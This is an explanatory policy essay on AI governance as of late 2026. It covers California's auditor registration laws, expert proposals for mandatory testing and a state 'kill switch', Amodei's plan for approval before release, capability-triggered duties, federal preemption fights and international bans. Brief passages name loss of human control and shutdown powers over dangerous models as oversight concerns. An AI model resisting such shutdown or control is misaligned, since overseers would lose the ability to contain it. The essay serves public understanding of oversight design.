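California's SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state approves "independent verification organizations" to assess AI. If a victim sues a developer, the developer can cite an audit in its defence, but the court doesn't have to accept it as proof of care. A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that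 could affect their judgement. They must also keep their reports for at least ten years.

California has decided who may audit AI companies before requiring any company to have an audit. If legislators later make audits compulsory, they will already have a list of auditors and rules for their independence. BSA objected that it was too early for a state scheme because national and international standards were still developing. But the scheme takes time to set up. Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete the auditor register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Even this accelerated schedule takes 15 months from signature to register, and the ban on unregistered auditors starts only in 2029. Illinois already has a law, SB 315, that will make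 audits compulsory, with the first due in 2028.

On 18 November, Newsom's four experts, including Hadfield, recommended going much further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would also license auditors and could revoke their licences.

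The experts asked the state to consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Unlike Hadfield's regulatory market, where developers choose, this would remove much of the auditors' incentive to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who checks companies | Compulsory? |
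|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Government | A licensed private regulator that the company chooses | Yes |
| FINRA, for stockbrokers | FINRA, with SEC approval | FINRA | Yes |
| Hassabis's proposal | One industry-funded body | The same body | Not at first |
| California's present laws | State law, with working groups to identify standards | Registered auditors | No |
| California experts' proposal | State | Licensed auditors, possibly assigned by officials | Yes |

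The experts also proposed a "kill switch". Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had a similar requirement. A shutdown power imposes little burden until someone uses it, so it is worth having on most timelines. But it works best on models that run on the developer's own computers, and it would do little about copies already downloaded or stolen.

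None of these recommendations is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### Approval before release

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a stricter proposal in June 2026. Until then his company had mainly supported transparency laws, including California's, New York's and Illinois's. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he thought rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that the dangers were now clear enough for binding regulation.

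Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it and can ground the aircraft later. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block or withdraw the model. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private bodies that the government authorises, as in a regulatory market.

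Certifying AI models would be harder than certifying aircraft. Engineers know how to test whether a wing will break, but evaluators have no equally reliable way to find everything a model can do. The FAA can take five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Speeding up the tests would make them less thorough, but long tests would delay release. If a model would earn $1 billion a month, a month's delay could cost its developer up to that much, probably far more than the tests themselves. Tests before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during development, which is one reason to prefer the California experts' plan to test at every stage.

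People disagree about whether the case for this scheme depends on when AGI arrives. Amodei defends it by pointing to existing cyber risks, and if those are as serious as he thinks, it could prevent enough harm to be worthwhile before then. Someone who thinks current models add little danger would support it only if AGI were fairly close. They disagree about b in the rough calculation, the harm the measure prevents each year, so a better forecast of AGI would not settle the dispute.

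Anthropic has published a legislative proposal and promised substantial money to support it. No federal law gives the government the powers Amodei describes.

### Duties that begin when a test detects a danger

Legislators can depend much less on predicting the date by writing a strict rule now that takes effect only when tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose security requirements would cost developers $5 billion a year and are worth that only once such models exist. If legislators start the requirements in 2030 and the ability appears in 2050, developers will have wasted $100 billion. If the requirements instead start only when a test detects the ability, and testing costs $100 million a year, the cost over those 20 years is $2 billion.

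Capability-based rules have support inside and outside the industry. Frontier developers already use capability triggers in their own safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* reports that a group of California experts recommended in 2025 that legal thresholds account for a model's abilities and number of users as well as the computation used to train it.

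The RAND researchers are wary of "trip wires" that would set off an automatic response. Officials struggle to specify a threshold in advance, people argue about its significance when a model crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Tests also make errors. Suppose 5 of every 100 models have a dangerous ability, and a test identifies dangerous and safe models correctly 90% of the time. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the 5 dangerous models and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. About two thirds of the models stopped by an automatic ban would therefore be harmless.

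A positive result could instead trigger closer examination, with restrictions to follow if a different test was also positive. The RAND researchers similarly recommend triggers for reconsidering a policy, such as when AI systems have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. Officials could not apply that trigger today, because only the companies know the percentage. The companies are reluctant to measure and share it on their own, since the figures might help competitors or attract regulators.

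The California experts would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would be useful on any timeline. They would also let the state limit the use of AI to design AI, which is much riskier. A limit could provide valuable time if AI research is close to sustaining itself without people, but it would mostly slow useful work if the feedback loop of AI improving AI is weak and fades by itself.

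### A voluntary accord and the fight over state laws

The federal government has so far preferred promises to enforceable rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord was quick to make because it needed no legislation, and outside audits are useful no matter when AGI arrives. But it is not legally enforceable, so a company falling behind a rival could weaken its controls without breaking any law.

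State laws are enforceable unless the federal government overrides, or preempts, them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state AI laws where the two conflict.

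None of these actions is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law. The actions may still have an effect without a court victory. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

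Congress could override state laws by passing a statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed doing so for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding duties on those developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version in which the federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. The full revised text is not yet public.

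Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argues that conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small businesses. His association estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue, based on the association's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If METR's time horizons doubled every four months for three years, they would grow 512-fold.

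One national register of models would be better than fifty, but a state that waits for Congress to create it may wait for years. A federal minimum would let states act in the meantime. In late November the National Governors Association also asked for a national framework that leaves states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

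The November 2026 elections made a complete federal override less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Trump could still veto the act.

### A UN agency or a ban

Designs for international institutions range from sharing information to stopping development. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can force a company to do anything, but independent advice is useful on any timeline. Glenn's proposed observatory for AGI research would be too.

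Comprehensive nuclear inspection took 26 years to establish. At that pace, a UN agency with powers to inspect AI, if begun in 2026, would be ready in 2052. Unless rival countries agreed much faster this time, it would help only if AGI came late. Governments that expect AGI in the 2030s could still start with simpler forms of cooperation, such as shared testing methods and a channel for reporting incidents.

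Some people want a ban on developing superintelligence instead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

What governments prohibit determines how much such a ban depends on timing. If superintelligence is fifty years away, forbidding only the final step costs almost nothing for decades. But nobody knows in advance which training run would be that step, so an enforceable ban would have to begin earlier, with large training runs or the chips they need. The proposed halt to making chips that can train frontier models would impose costs immediately. It would be worthwhile if superintelligence were near and the halt prevented a catastrophe, but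 very expensive if superintelligence were far off. No country has enacted either kind of ban.

### The designs side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Design | Does its value depend on when AGI arrives? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Register of frontier models | No | Proposal; New York's RAISE Act has a narrower duty for developers to register |
| Register of AI agents | No, but it depends on how widely people use agents | Proposal |
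| Public testing bodies | No | Operating in Britain and the US, without a general power to demand models |
| Incident reporting | No | Law in California, New York and Illinois; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Regulatory market | Little, if it also covers existing harms | Proposal |
| Auditor register and voluntary verification | No | Law in California; register due by 1 December 2027 |
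| Compulsory audits | Little, unless they are very expensive | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028; recommended in California |
| Hassabis's standards body | Little | Proposal |
| Emergency shutdown power | Little | Recommended in California |
| Amodei's approval before release | Disputed, because people disagree about present harm | Proposal |
| Duties triggered by measured capabilities | Little, if the tests are reliable | In companies' own policies; proposed for federal law |
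| Limits on using AI to design AI | Yes, worth most if self-improvement is near | Recommended in California |
| White House accord | No | Signed, but voluntary and unenforceable |
| UN inspection agency | Yes, likely to be ready only if AGI comes late | Proposal |
| Ban on frontier training or chips | Yes, worth most if AGI is near | Proposal |
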